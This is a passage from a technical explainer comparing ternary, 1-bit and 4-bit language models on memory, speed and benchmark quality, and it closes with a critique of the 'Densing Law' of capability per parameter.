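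Microsoft compared BitNet's quality with that of the 4-bit Qwen versions on only the three benchmarks in the earlier table of Qwen's rounding losses. BitNet averaged 55.0, about 3 points above the GPTQ version and 4 above the AWQ version. It scored clearly higher on school maths and following instructions, but 5 points lower than the GPTQ version on MMLU. The comparison leaves out competition maths and code, where the 16-bit Qwen led BitNet by 10 and 12 points and a 4-bit version might well have stayed ahead.

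Ma and colleagues did not measure their energy figures but calculated them from published estimates of the energy a 7-nanometre chip uses for each operation. A 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 0.50 picojoules, and an 8-bit addition uses 0.007, which is 71 times less. A model with 8-bit integers would use 0.077 picojoules per multiplication and addition, so the ratio would fall to 11. The calculation assumes a chip that skips the multiplications. It also leaves out the energy for moving weights from memory to the processor, which ternary weights should reduce too.

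The speed was measured, and BitNet was 2.2 times as fast as the 16-bit Qwen even though its weights were 6.5 times smaller. The vocabulary table is probably part of the reason, because the model uses it to score every possible next token and so has to read all of it each time. Malekar, Elbtity and Zand (2024), in *MatMul or No MatMul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs*, analyse this kind of limit with a version of Amdahl's law, a standard rule for partial speed-ups. Applied to memory, the rule is:

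overall reduction = 1 ÷ (share left alone + share compressed ÷ compression factor)

About 14% of 2B4T's parameters are in the vocabulary table, which stays at 16 bits. Cutting the other 86% from 16 bits to 2 makes the whole model about 4 times smaller, instead of the 8 times it would be if every parameter were cut. Even if that 86% took no space, the model would be only about 7 times smaller.

### Does the gap to 16-bit models close with size?

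Microsoft's central claim is that ternary models catch up with 16-bit ones as they grow. In the 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same 100 billion tokens. At 700 million parameters, the ternary model had a perplexity of 12.87, compared with 12.33 for the 16-bit model. At 1.3 billion the figures were 11.29 and 11.25, and at 3 billion the ternary model was slightly ahead, at 9.91 against 10.04.

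The TriLM experiments are a better test because Kaushal and colleagues trained nine pairs, with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. At 3.9 billion, the ternary model roughly matched its twin on common-sense and knowledge benchmarks but still predicted web text less well. For a model with N parameters, their fitted formulas are:

ternary loss = 185 ÷ N^0.26 + 1.76

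16-bit loss = 159 ÷ N^0.26 + 1.67

Kaushal and colleagues conclude that the difference becomes insignificant at large sizes, but their formulas don't support this. The first term in each shrinks towards zero as N grows, while the constants stay 0.09 apart. A difference of 0.09 in loss makes the ternary model's perplexity about 9% higher. The formulas put the difference in perplexity at about 19% for models with 3.9 billion parameters, narrowing towards 9% as size increases. However, a fit to models this small is a weak basis for predicting much larger ones.

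They also argue that larger models need less precision, since the entropy of their weights is lower. One of the two measures they use depends only on how widely the weights are spread:

entropy = ½ × log2(2πe × variance of the weights)

This measure falls whenever all the weights shrink, even if their relative sizes stay the same. A ternary layer's scale already accounts for such a change, so the measure is little help in judging how many values a weight needs.

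Newer results from OpenBMB, a Chinese developer of small open-weight models, suggest that the gap may widen again. OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B* compares four ternary models with 16-bit models of the same size from its MiniCPM4 family on 11 benchmarks.

| Parameters | 16 bits | Ternary | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.7 | 52.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 billion | 65.3 | 63.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 billion | 74.4 | 72.3 | 2.1 |
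| 8 billion | 81.3 | 77.8 | 3.5 |

OpenBMB says the 8-billion-parameter model retains 95.7% of the original's performance. But on school maths its score fell from 91.5 to 85.8, so it got 14% of the problems wrong instead of 8.5%. A model that already answers most questions correctly can keep most of its score and still make many more mistakes.

Very small ternary models do much worse. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a 132-million-parameter ternary model on children's stories. It predicted new stories far worse than a 32-bit twin, with a perplexity of 58.4 against 28.3. They stress that the ternary model did about as well on new text as on its training text, while the twin did much worse on new text, which shows that the ternary model overfitted less.

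### How the newer models were made

Not every ternary model was ternary from the start of training. Kaushal and colleagues describe in detail how they trained TriLM with ternary weights from the first step, while keeping the activations at higher precision. BitCPM-CANN's starting point is less clear. Georganas and colleagues list it as trained from scratch, but OpenBMB describes quantisation-aware training followed by distillation, without saying whether the training began with random weights.

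The largest recent model of this kind is DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026), a mixture-of-experts reasoning model that has 20 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them per token. Its file is 5.31 GB, or 2.1 bits per parameter. It generated 218 tokens per second on a Mac mini with Apple's M4 chip. The M4 reads memory at 120 GB per second and the active parameters take up about 0.27 GB, so memory bandwidth limits the model to around 450 tokens per second, about twice the measured speed.

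DeepGrove doesn't explain how it trained Maple or compare it with a 16-bit version, so nobody outside the company can tell how much quality the model loses by using ternary weights. DeepGrove says it designed the model from the start to run on personal devices, and that the model can solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it warns that the model had little training for agent tasks and may do poorly on them. DeepGrove's benchmark comparison uses what it calls a "dense output head", and it doesn't say whether the speed test used the same one.

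### Why ternary models need special software

A ternary model may be no faster or more energy-efficient than a normal model when run in ordinary software. The model card for Microsoft's *bitnet-b1.58-2B-4T* warns users not to expect any gain in speed or energy with Transformers, the most widely used library for running open-weight models, where BitNet may even be slower than a normal model. Nargund and Shukla also found almost no speed gain on standard graphics-card software, where their ternary model took 9.41 milliseconds per token and its 32-bit counterpart took 9.52.

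A general program has no instructions for ternary weights, so it usually expands them into larger numbers before multiplying. Fast ternary software keeps the weights packed until just before multiplying. Microsoft's program for graphics cards stores four weights in each byte and unpacks them only after loading them into the chip's small fast memory. *1-bit AI Infra*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, describes bitnet.cpp, which Microsoft built specifically to run BitNet on ordinary processors. Georganas and colleagues say that bitnet.cpp is faster than standard llama.cpp but still much slower than the hardware allows.

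Each new ternary model may need changes to the software that runs it. According to the notes for *maple preview gguf*, an outside developer's conversion of Maple, none of its files run in standard llama.cpp, so users need a modified copy. OpenBMB's main BitCPM files avoid the problem by storing the ternary values as ordinary 16-bit numbers. These files run anywhere but save no memory, so OpenBMB also provides files for llama.cpp.

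### Why no flagship model is ternary

As of December 2026, no leading laboratory is known to have trained a large flagship model in ternary, although companies that offer only hosted models rarely disclose their number formats. The largest model in Intel's survey has 235 billion parameters, but it was converted from a finished Qwen model. Microsoft's report on 2B4T listed models with 7 and 13 billion parameters as future work.

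No laboratory seems to have explained this publicly, but a plausible reason is economic. Ternary weights save nothing during training, because the latent weights and gradients still need high precision. OpenBMB found ternary training 4.5% slower than full-precision training. The savings come only when the model runs, and a developer can get many of them later by adapting a finished model. Microsoft has done this itself. *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report*, by Xu, Song and colleagues, describes using gradual QAT to make the language model inside an existing speech recogniser ternary. A developer who starts from a 16-bit model can also make 8-bit and 4-bit versions, while one who trains in ternary has to commit before knowing how good the result will be.

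Hosted providers also have less to gain from ternary weights than Microsoft's figures suggest. In the 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on two data-centre cards with 160 GB of memory in total. The ternary version produced 2,977 tokens per second and the 16-bit version 333, because the smaller weights left room to serve 176 requests at once instead of 16. The test measured only speed and memory, and the paper gives no quality results above 3.9 billion parameters. The 16-bit weights filled about 140 GB. At 4 bits they would take 35 GB and leave 125 GB free, while ternary weights stored in 2 bits would leave about 142 GB. Having 14% more room for conversations is a much weaker reason for a company to change how it trains its most expensive model. Data-centre chips also support 4-bit formats such as NVFP4 directly, but not ternary ones.

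The risk to quality is hard to judge at that scale. The largest natively trained ternary model with a published comparison to a 16-bit model of the same size is OpenBMB's, with 8 billion parameters. It lost more points in that comparison than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions did in theirs.

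## For the same memory, is it better to have more parameters or more bits?

Eight gigabytes of memory can hold 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 14 billion at 4.5 bits, 32 billion at 2 bits or 37 billion at 1.75 bits, which is the size of tightly packed ternary weights including their scaling factors. Larger models usually score higher, but coarser rounding usually lowers scores. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the developer trained the model to tolerate the rounding.

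### From 4 bits downwards

In *The Case for 4-bit Precision* (2023), Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer took trained models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, rounded their weights to between 3 and 8 bits, and compared accuracy at equal total size. Accuracy was almost always highest at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the number of parameters that fit and loses little accuracy, but at 3 bits the damage from rounding outweighed the benefit of the extra parameters. Kumar and colleagues later put the best precision nearer 6 bits.

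QAT changes the answer because it reduces the quality loss at low precision. Meta's *ParetoQ* study applied QAT to eight models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, at 1-bit, ternary, 2-bit, 3-bit and 4-bit precision. With equal memory, the ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models performed about equally well and usually beat the 4-bit ones, while the 1-bit models were clearly behind. Of the three leading formats, *ParetoQ* favours 2-bit because processors unpack it more easily.

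The low-bit models needed more training to reach their best accuracy. At 3 and 4 bits, accuracy stopped improving after about 10 billion tokens of QAT, and the weights changed by 10 to 20%. At 2 bits and below, accuracy took about 30 billion tokens to level off, and the weights changed by about 40%. According to Meta, this is because QAT adjusts the existing model at 3 bits and above but largely rebuilds it below that.

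The largest model in the size comparison had 3 billion parameters. Meta also made a ternary Llama 3 8B, whose gap to the 16-bit model was 38% smaller than with BitNet's method. That shows Meta's training method is better, but not that a ternary model with 8 billion parameters beats a 4-bit model that uses the same memory.

### A direct test at 7.8 GB

In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly the experiment needed to answer the 8 GB question. The group, at the German company Aleph Alpha and the chip maker Graphcore, trained three models of about 7.8 GB each on the same 150 billion tokens. One has 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, another 12 billion at 4 bits, and the third 31 billion at 1 bit. The two low-bit models used QAT from step 1,000 onwards. Their grid values came from clustering the weights, so they lie where weights are most common instead of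 at even intervals.

| Test | 4B, 16 bits | 12B, 4 bits | 31B, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.2 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval Instruct (writing code) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
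| Average of 11 tests | 38.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 |

The 16-bit model scored lower than both of the others on every test. Going from 4 bits to 1 bit improved results far less than going from 16 bits to 4, and the 4-bit model still scored higher than the 1-bit model on school maths and following instructions. It was also faster, generating 79 tokens per second on a data-centre card, compared with 61 for the 1-bit model. Both read about the same number of bytes, but unpacking 1-bit weights and handling a larger model's activations take extra time.

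All three models are weak by current standards. The largest was trained on about 5 tokens per parameter, compared with thousands for a modern small model. Heavily trained models seem to lose more from rounding, so this setup may favour the 1-bit model. The 1-bit model also took roughly eight times as much computation to train as the 4-billion-parameter one, since each token passes through eight times as many parameters. That doesn't affect home users, but it is a reason for developers not to release such models.

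Maskey and colleagues also fitted a formula to smaller runs, with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. It converts a model's real size into the size of an unrounded model with the same capacity:

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ 3.32))

For a budget of 8 GB it gives:

| Bits per weight, with scales | Parameters that fit | Share that counts | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 billion | 99% | 4.0 billion |
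| 4.25 | 15.1 billion | 72% | 10.9 billion |
| 2.25 | 28.4 billion | 49% | 14.0 billion |
| 1.25 | 51.2 billion | 31% | 16.1 billion |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that the best choice is the lowest precision that trains stably. But their formula would favour lower precision whatever constant replaced 3.32, because each additional bit adds less than the one before, so the effective parameters per gigabyte rise as the bits fall. The measurements affect only the size of the gain. The table is more informative because it shows the gains shrinking at each step down in precision. Most of the gain comes from moving down from 16 bits, which agrees with the tests of the three large models.

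*pQuant* (2026) suggests caution about the last step. 1-bit and ternary BitNet models kept trailing a 16-bit model as all of them grew to 1.3 billion parameters. Adding a few 8-bit parts nearly closed the gap at the largest size. The comparison matches models by parameters instead of memory, so it doesn't contradict Maskey and colleagues, but it suggests that mixing precisions may work better than using the lowest precision throughout a model.

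### Ternary, 2 bits or a mixture

In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) of Microsoft work out how much each step in precision reduces rounding error. They rounded random, normally distributed weights in groups of 128, each group with its own scale, and measured the average squared error as a share of the weights' variance.

| Grid | Bits per weight, with scales | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 1.71 | 0.190 |
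| −2, −1, 0, 1 | 2.125 | 0.150 |
| −4 to 3 | 3.125 | 0.041 |

Going from ternary to 2 bits takes 24% more memory and removes only 21% of the error. Storing 71% of the weights as ternary and 29% in 3 bits takes the same memory as 2 bits, an average of 2.125 bits per weight, and has a slightly smaller error, 0.146. Sukthanker and Cameron's program therefore gives 3 bits to the layers where errors do the most harm and makes most of the rest ternary. Part of the weakness of 2 bits comes from this lopsided grid, and the balanced grid in *ParetoQ* would do better.

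They also show that standard tests can easily miss the damage. Leaving out steps of their method barely changed the average score of a 2-bit Qwen3 1.7B on seven question-answering tasks, which stayed between 53.7 and 54.8. On MATH-500, which requires long worked solutions, the score fell from 43.0 to between 28.4 and 37.0. Equal-memory comparisons that rely on short answers could therefore make low precision look better than it is.

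The larger model lost much less accuracy when compressed. The best compressed version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 0.52 GB and scored 73.0 on MATH-500, against 91.2 at 16 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.74 GB by the same method scored 94.8, against 97.5 at 16 bits. The small model takes about 3.4 GB at 16 bits, so for nearly the same memory, the compressed 14-billion-parameter model got 5% of the problems wrong instead of 9%. A 7- or 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would be a stronger competitor to the compressed 14-billion-parameter model than the small model at 16 bits.

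Weights also compete for memory with the KV cache. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) counts the memory used by both, with models at 4, 8 and 16 bits. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with room for 10,000 tokens beat a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits with room for 18,000. Up to about 4 GB, the size of a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, extra memory helped more when used for a bigger model. Above that, it helped more when used for longer answers, until accuracy stopped rising.

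### Converting a finished model to ternary weights

Few developers train large ternary models from the start, so anyone who wants one with 30 billion parameters has to convert an existing model. Conversion methods differ mainly in how much training they use.

Tequila uses the most retraining, 10 billion tokens, and addresses a problem specific to ternary weights. Latent weights close to zero round to 0, and many stay there because the straight-through estimator gives them gradients that carry little information about whether they should move. Tequila lets these stuck weights add a small constant to the layer's output during training, which gives them a useful gradient so they can start contributing again. Wang and colleagues point out that Tequila's tests cover only the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

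Their own method, CAT-Q, uses its 512 text samples to learn, for each group of weights, a shift, a scale and the threshold below which a weight becomes 0. It reaches the three values gradually, by replacing each weight W with

f(W) = [tanh(s × (W − Δ)) + tanh(s × (W + Δ))] ÷ (2 × tanh(s))

where Δ is the threshold and s sets how sharp the steps are. When s is close to 0, the formula returns the weight unchanged. With Δ at 0.5 and s at 5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.95 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.12. At s = 30, they are 1 and 0 to several decimal places. The program raises s in steps during calibration, so the scales and thresholds can adapt before the final rounding to exact ternary values.

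Wang and colleagues report that the converted models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, outperform BitNet models of similar size. This is a weak test, because those BitNet models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, while the models that CAT-Q started from were trained on trillions. A home user needs to know how much worse the ternary version is than its 16-bit original and than a smaller 4-bit model.

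*TWLA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids retraining. A trained model's weights usually cluster in a single hump around zero, which three values represent poorly. TWLA multiplies the weights by a rotation matrix chosen to gather them around three centres, then gives each row its own offset as well as a scale. It also rounds the activations to 4 bits, giving more bits to the layers that need them.

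*Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) applied TWLA's weight steps to Qwen3 4B on a gaming graphics card with 12 GB of memory and left the activations at 16 bits. The converted weights averaged 1.64 bits.

| Test | 16 bits | Ternary |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 84.7 | 81.4 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 66.0 | 61.6 |
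| HellaSwag (likely endings to a passage) | 59.5 | 52.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 54.0 | 38.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 68.5 | 51.0 |
| Average of ten scores | 64.5 | 54.7 |

The model still performed fairly well when the answer was in its input, but badly when it had to recall facts. Perplexity rose by 30 to 46%, depending on the text.

The conversion also saved much less memory than one would expect from "1.64 bits". The file was still 3.96 GiB, down from 8.29 GiB, partly because the vocabulary tables, which hold 17% of the parameters, stayed at 16 bits. That is only slightly smaller than a plain 8-bit version of the same model, and 8-bit rounding normally does little harm, so the conversion is clearly a bad choice at equal memory. Better packing would help, because the tables and the ternary weights together need only about 2.3 GB.

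### Bonsai 27B

The strongest case for low precision at this size is Bonsai 27B, which Prism ML released in July 2026. Prism ML made ternary and 1-bit versions from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, converting the vocabulary tables too. Prism ML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf* gives average scores over 15 benchmarks, with the models reasoning at length before they answer.

| Version | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
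| Qwen3.6 27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 85.1 |
| 4-bit file (5.2 bits on average) | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| "2-bit" file (2.8 bits on average) | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 7.2 GB | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

Ternary Bonsai is smaller than the ordinary 2-bit file and scores almost 8 points higher. The ordinary file does worst on long reasoning. It scores 57.5 on AIME 2026, compared with 87.5 for Bonsai and 93.3 for the original.

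Prism ML says the ternary version keeps 95% of the original's intelligence, which is the ratio of their scores, 80.5 and 85.1. As with OpenBMB's ternary models, the loss looks larger when measured by mistakes, since the ternary version got 19.5% of answers wrong and the original 14.9%, an increase of nearly a third. The losses were also uneven.

| Category | 16 bits | Ternary Bonsai |
|---|---|---|
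| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| Agents and tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 |

The 1-bit version's agent score dropped further, to 66.0, so it failed about 70% more often than the original. Prism ML itself warns that long coding tasks, in which an agent edits many files and runs tests, are not yet a strength of the release.

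### The "intelligence density" metric

Prism ML ranks models by

density = −log2(1 − score ÷ 100) ÷ size in GB

Because of the logarithm, a model gains more by going from 90 to 95, which halves its error rate, than by going from 50 to 55. This is reasonable, since the first improvement is harder. Ternary Bonsai scores 0.40, the 1-bit version 0.53, and the best ordinary file 0.20.

The ternary figure uses a size of 5.9 GB, the theoretical minimum, but the file currently takes up 7.2 GB, which gives a density of 0.33. With the five-to-a-byte packing that Georganas and colleagues describe, the language model would take about 6.0 GB, close to the minimum. The comparison also understates the density of the 4-bit QAT version of Gemma 4 31B, because Prism ML lists its size as 23.3 GB, while Google lists 19.2 GB.

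A more basic problem is that dividing by size favours small models almost without limit. A 0.5 GB model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score 25% and have a density of 0.83, well above either version of Bonsai. A user in the discussions on Prism ML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf* complained about feeding "raw" benchmark scores into the formula, and subtracting the score for guessing would fix this particular problem. But density would still be the wrong guide for someone with a fixed amount of memory, who gains nothing by leaving some of it empty and should pick the best-scoring model that fits.

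### Tests by people outside the company

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, tested the 1-bit version on four sets of coding problems. They work at Texas A&M University and Apple, and had no stake in Bonsai. The last column shows how many attempts the 1-bit model needed to match one attempt by the 16-bit original.

| Test | 16 bits | 1-bit Bonsai | Attempts to catch up |
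|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3 | 85.5 | 2 |
| MBPP+ | 77.2 | 68.9 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8 | 14.6 | 2 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7 | 19.2 | 2 |

The losses of 2 to 8 points broadly support Prism ML's account. Over 50 attempts, the two versions solved almost the same share of problems at least once, so rounding made correct programs rarer but still possible.

Extra attempts help only if the user can recognise the correct one. Galanti and colleagues let the program pick an answer by running tests that came with each problem, and many real tasks come without any. The attempts also take time. Batching makes several answers at once cheap, but only up to a point:

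number of answers at almost no extra cost = bytes per weight × calculations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

1-bit Bonsai has about 14 times fewer bytes per weight than the original, so it reaches this limit about 14 times sooner. On an Apple laptop with an M3 Max chip, four attempts by the 1-bit model took longer than one by the 16-bit model. On an M5 Pro, the four attempts were about 1.6 times as fast as the single one. A laptop owner would more naturally compare the 1-bit model with the 17.6 GB 4-bit version, which loses almost no quality.

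Independent evidence on the ternary version of Bonsai 27B is thinner. Sukthanker and Cameron tested the smallest ternary model in the same family, which has 1.7 billion parameters. It scored 46.4 on MATH-500, against 91.2 for the 16-bit original. This agrees with their finding that small models lose the most accuracy, and is little evidence of how the 27-billion-parameter model performs.

Users on the discussion page disagree. One called the 1-bit version "phenomenal", and another dismissed the model as garbage. The most specific complaint, which drew 14 reactions, is that the ternary version's Russian is severely degraded and slips into English. Prism ML's text benchmarks are all in English, so they could not have revealed such a problem. The complaint also fits results from other models, where rounding below 4 bits damaged some other languages far more than English.

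### Ternary 27B against 4-bit 12B

Google's 4-bit QAT version of Gemma 4 12B is a 7.2 GB file, the same size as ternary Bonsai, but nobody seems to have run both models on the same tests. Prism ML compared Bonsai only with other models of about 30 billion parameters.

The closest comparison is on LiveCodeBench, where Prism ML reports 82.8 for the 27-billion-parameter ternary Bonsai, and Xu, Li and colleagues measured 83.0 for Qwen3.5 9B after 4-bit QAT, in a file of about 5 GB. This is weak evidence, because the two groups may have used different problems and settings. Still, it suggests that a good 4-bit model can compete with a ternary model that has three times as many parameters, at least in coding.

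The 12B model uses less memory while running. 3h4x measured it at about 8.0 GB with a 32,768-token context. Prism ML measured ternary Bonsai at 8.4 GB with a 4,000-token context and 14.7 GB with 100,000 tokens, which implies about 10 GB at 32,000. Compressing Bonsai's KV cache to 4 bits cuts the 100,000-token figure to 10.1 GB. With a context of about 32,000 tokens, both models would fit comfortably on a 12 GB card but not on an 8 GB card.

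Bonsai is worth trying for maths and self-contained coding in English, where it lost least. For other languages, or for agents whose mistakes could have serious consequences, the 4-bit 12B model is the safer choice until someone tests the two side by side. The 12B model also runs at full speed in ordinary software, while Prism ML tells users to run Bonsai with the company's own copy of llama.cpp.

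## How much has capability per parameter risen since 2022?

Rounding the weights fits more parameters into the same memory, and models of a given size also do much better on most tests than they did a few years ago. The gain varies greatly by test. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters have gone from scoring no better than guessing on hard science questions to scoring around 80%, but models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts.

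### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a single number for ability per parameter:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model, built to one fixed recipe, would need to match its score. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would has a density of 3.

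Nobody has to train the 12-billion-parameter reference model, because the researchers estimate its score from much smaller ones. They trained six models with 5 million to 828 million parameters, giving each 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. They then measured each model's loss on worked answers to benchmark questions and fitted

loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. Most models this small only guess at the answers, so they can't show what score a given loss leads to. For that, the researchers used larger, well-trained models and fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score.

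To find a model's density, they read both curves backwards. The score gives a loss, and the loss gives the number of parameters that the reference model would need if it had trained on a fixed D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

effective parameters = [a ÷ (loss − b ÷ D₀^β)]^(1/α)

Xiao and colleagues measured the capability density of 29 open models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, maths and code. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, reached about 3. Density therefore doubled at least 4.9 times in 16 months, or once every 3.3 months. They got the same rate by fitting a line to the record densities over time, and named the trend the Densing Law.

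The published version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 51 models released up to April 2025. The doubling time is now 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

### What the doubling time depends on

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. Using MMLU alone, they traced density back to GPT-3 in 2020. Density doubled about every 4.7 months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and every 3.1 months afterwards.

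The reference model is a bigger problem. Its largest trained version has 0.8 billion parameters, so an effective size of 27 billion, such as Gemma 2 9B's, is an extrapolation to more than 30 times that size. The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in loss. If α were 0.26, as in the TriLM fit described earlier, a model that reduced the part of its loss above the floor of b ÷ D₀^β by 10% would gain 50% in effective size. A model whose loss fell below the floor would have no effective size, because no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could match it, however large.

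The paper also concludes from the law that the number of parameters needed to match today's best model halves about every three months. This can't hold for long at any fixed level of ability. Between February 2023 and April 2025, a doubling every 3.5 months is a factor of about 170, so a model with 40 million parameters should have matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1. No model that small is known to come close. The law describes the best ratio of capability to parameters that any model has reached, and the record-setting models had billions of parameters.

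The researchers also have a stake in the result, because they work at Tsinghua and the company ModelBest, which develop the MiniCPM family of small models. One of these, MiniCPM-3 4B, shared the record density of about 3 in the 2024 paper. The reference models were trained on MiniCPM-3 4B's training text.

### Scores at a fixed size

A simpler check is to compare models of about the same size, which needs no reference model. GPQA Diamond's science questions have four options each, so guessing gives 25%, and MMLU-Pro's questions have up to ten. The table gives percentages from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, except for the last row, which comes from Qwen's model card.

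| Released | Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 8.0 billion | 30.0 | 41.0 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 26.0 | 48.0 |
| March 2025 | EXAONE Deep 7.8B | 7.8 billion | 62.6 | – |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 61.0 | 74.0 |
| August 2025 | Hunyuan 7B | 7.5 billion | 60.1 | 57.8 |
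| March 2026 | Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 81.7 | 82.5 |

Mistral 7B did worse than guessing, perhaps because some of its answers were unusable. The two Llama models were barely above it. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is

share known = (score − 25) ÷ 75

This gives 7% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for a model that scores 61, and 76% for Qwen3.5 9B. Nearly all of the rise came after July 2024, when developers began training small models to reason at length before answering.

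Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so real progress may be somewhat slower than the scores suggest. GPQA Diamond also distinguishes less well between models as scores approach the maximum. Qwen reports a score of 85.5 for the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, less than 4 points above the 9B version, which has a third as many parameters.

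GPQA only appeared in 2023, so extending the series back to 2022 takes an older test, such as MATH, a collection of competition problems from 2021. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pools results for about 7,000 open models from 2022 to early 2026 and fits a curve for the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size and date exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, the fitted score rises from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The final MMLU-Pro score is far below Qwen's 82.5, probably because the leaderboard procedure used in the paper gives models much less room to reason.

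Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on many models and combines the results into an index. Its *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (May 2026) reports a score of 17.9 for OpenBMB's 1-billion-parameter model, ahead of the best 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5 2B, at 16.3. Both models came out in 2026, so the number of parameters needed to reach this level halved within a few months, about as fast as the Densing Law implies. This is only one pair of models, though, and OpenBMB is a joint project of ModelBest and a Tsinghua laboratory.

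In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenBMB's next model, with 2.6 billion parameters, a score of 15 on a revised index. That was the highest score for any open model below 4 billion parameters, and one point below the score of a model about three times its size.

### Where the gains came from

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and cleaner training text. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In the loss formula, more training tokens (D) shrink the second term but leave the first, a ÷ N^α, unchanged, so a model with a fixed number of parameters (N) gains less and less from additional text. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times the text also requires ten times the computation.

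In a footnote to *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) object that density may have risen simply because developers spent more computation on small models. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this objection. When they compared models with the same training computation instead of the same size, the best attainable scores barely changed between mid-2024 and early 2025 on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Newer models, up to March 2026, also mostly stayed under the older limits. The clear exception was maths, where the limit kept rising.

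Training methods have improved too, but more slowly than density. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). The paper treats growth in effective computation as growth in effective parameters plus growth in effective data, so better methods alone would double effective parameters no faster than every 8 months. By that rough measure, better methods explain at most about 40% of the growth in density. The two estimates cover different years and tests, so this share could easily be wrong.

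**Better data** is the cause outsiders know least about. Developers filter web text for quality and have larger models write additional training text. OpenBMB sorts its training data into tiers, and its *MiniCPM5 1B* describes training in three stages: general language ability, then data closer to the tasks the model is for, then post-training. A recipe like this changes the type of data, the amount and the schedule at once, so the finished model's scores can't show how much each change contributed.

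Training on data that resembles the test questions would also raise scores without making a model more useful. Zhang and colleagues tested 90 models for this by checking whether those released after the 2025 AIME maths competition did better on its problems than their scores on older maths problems would predict. They did slightly better, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). The test can't detect leaks of the older problems.

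Early attempts to raise density through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, mostly failed. Of the five distilled models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model it came from. The other four, three based on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Gemma 2 27B, were less dense. The researchers suspect that developers hadn't trained the small models for long enough.

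Copying a larger model's written reasoning works much better. Several groups trained Qwen2.5 32B further without adding parameters, and Epoch AI lists scores for three of the resulting models.

| Model | Further training | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | none | 47.0 | 70.0 |
| s1-32B | a larger model's written reasoning | 59.6 | – |
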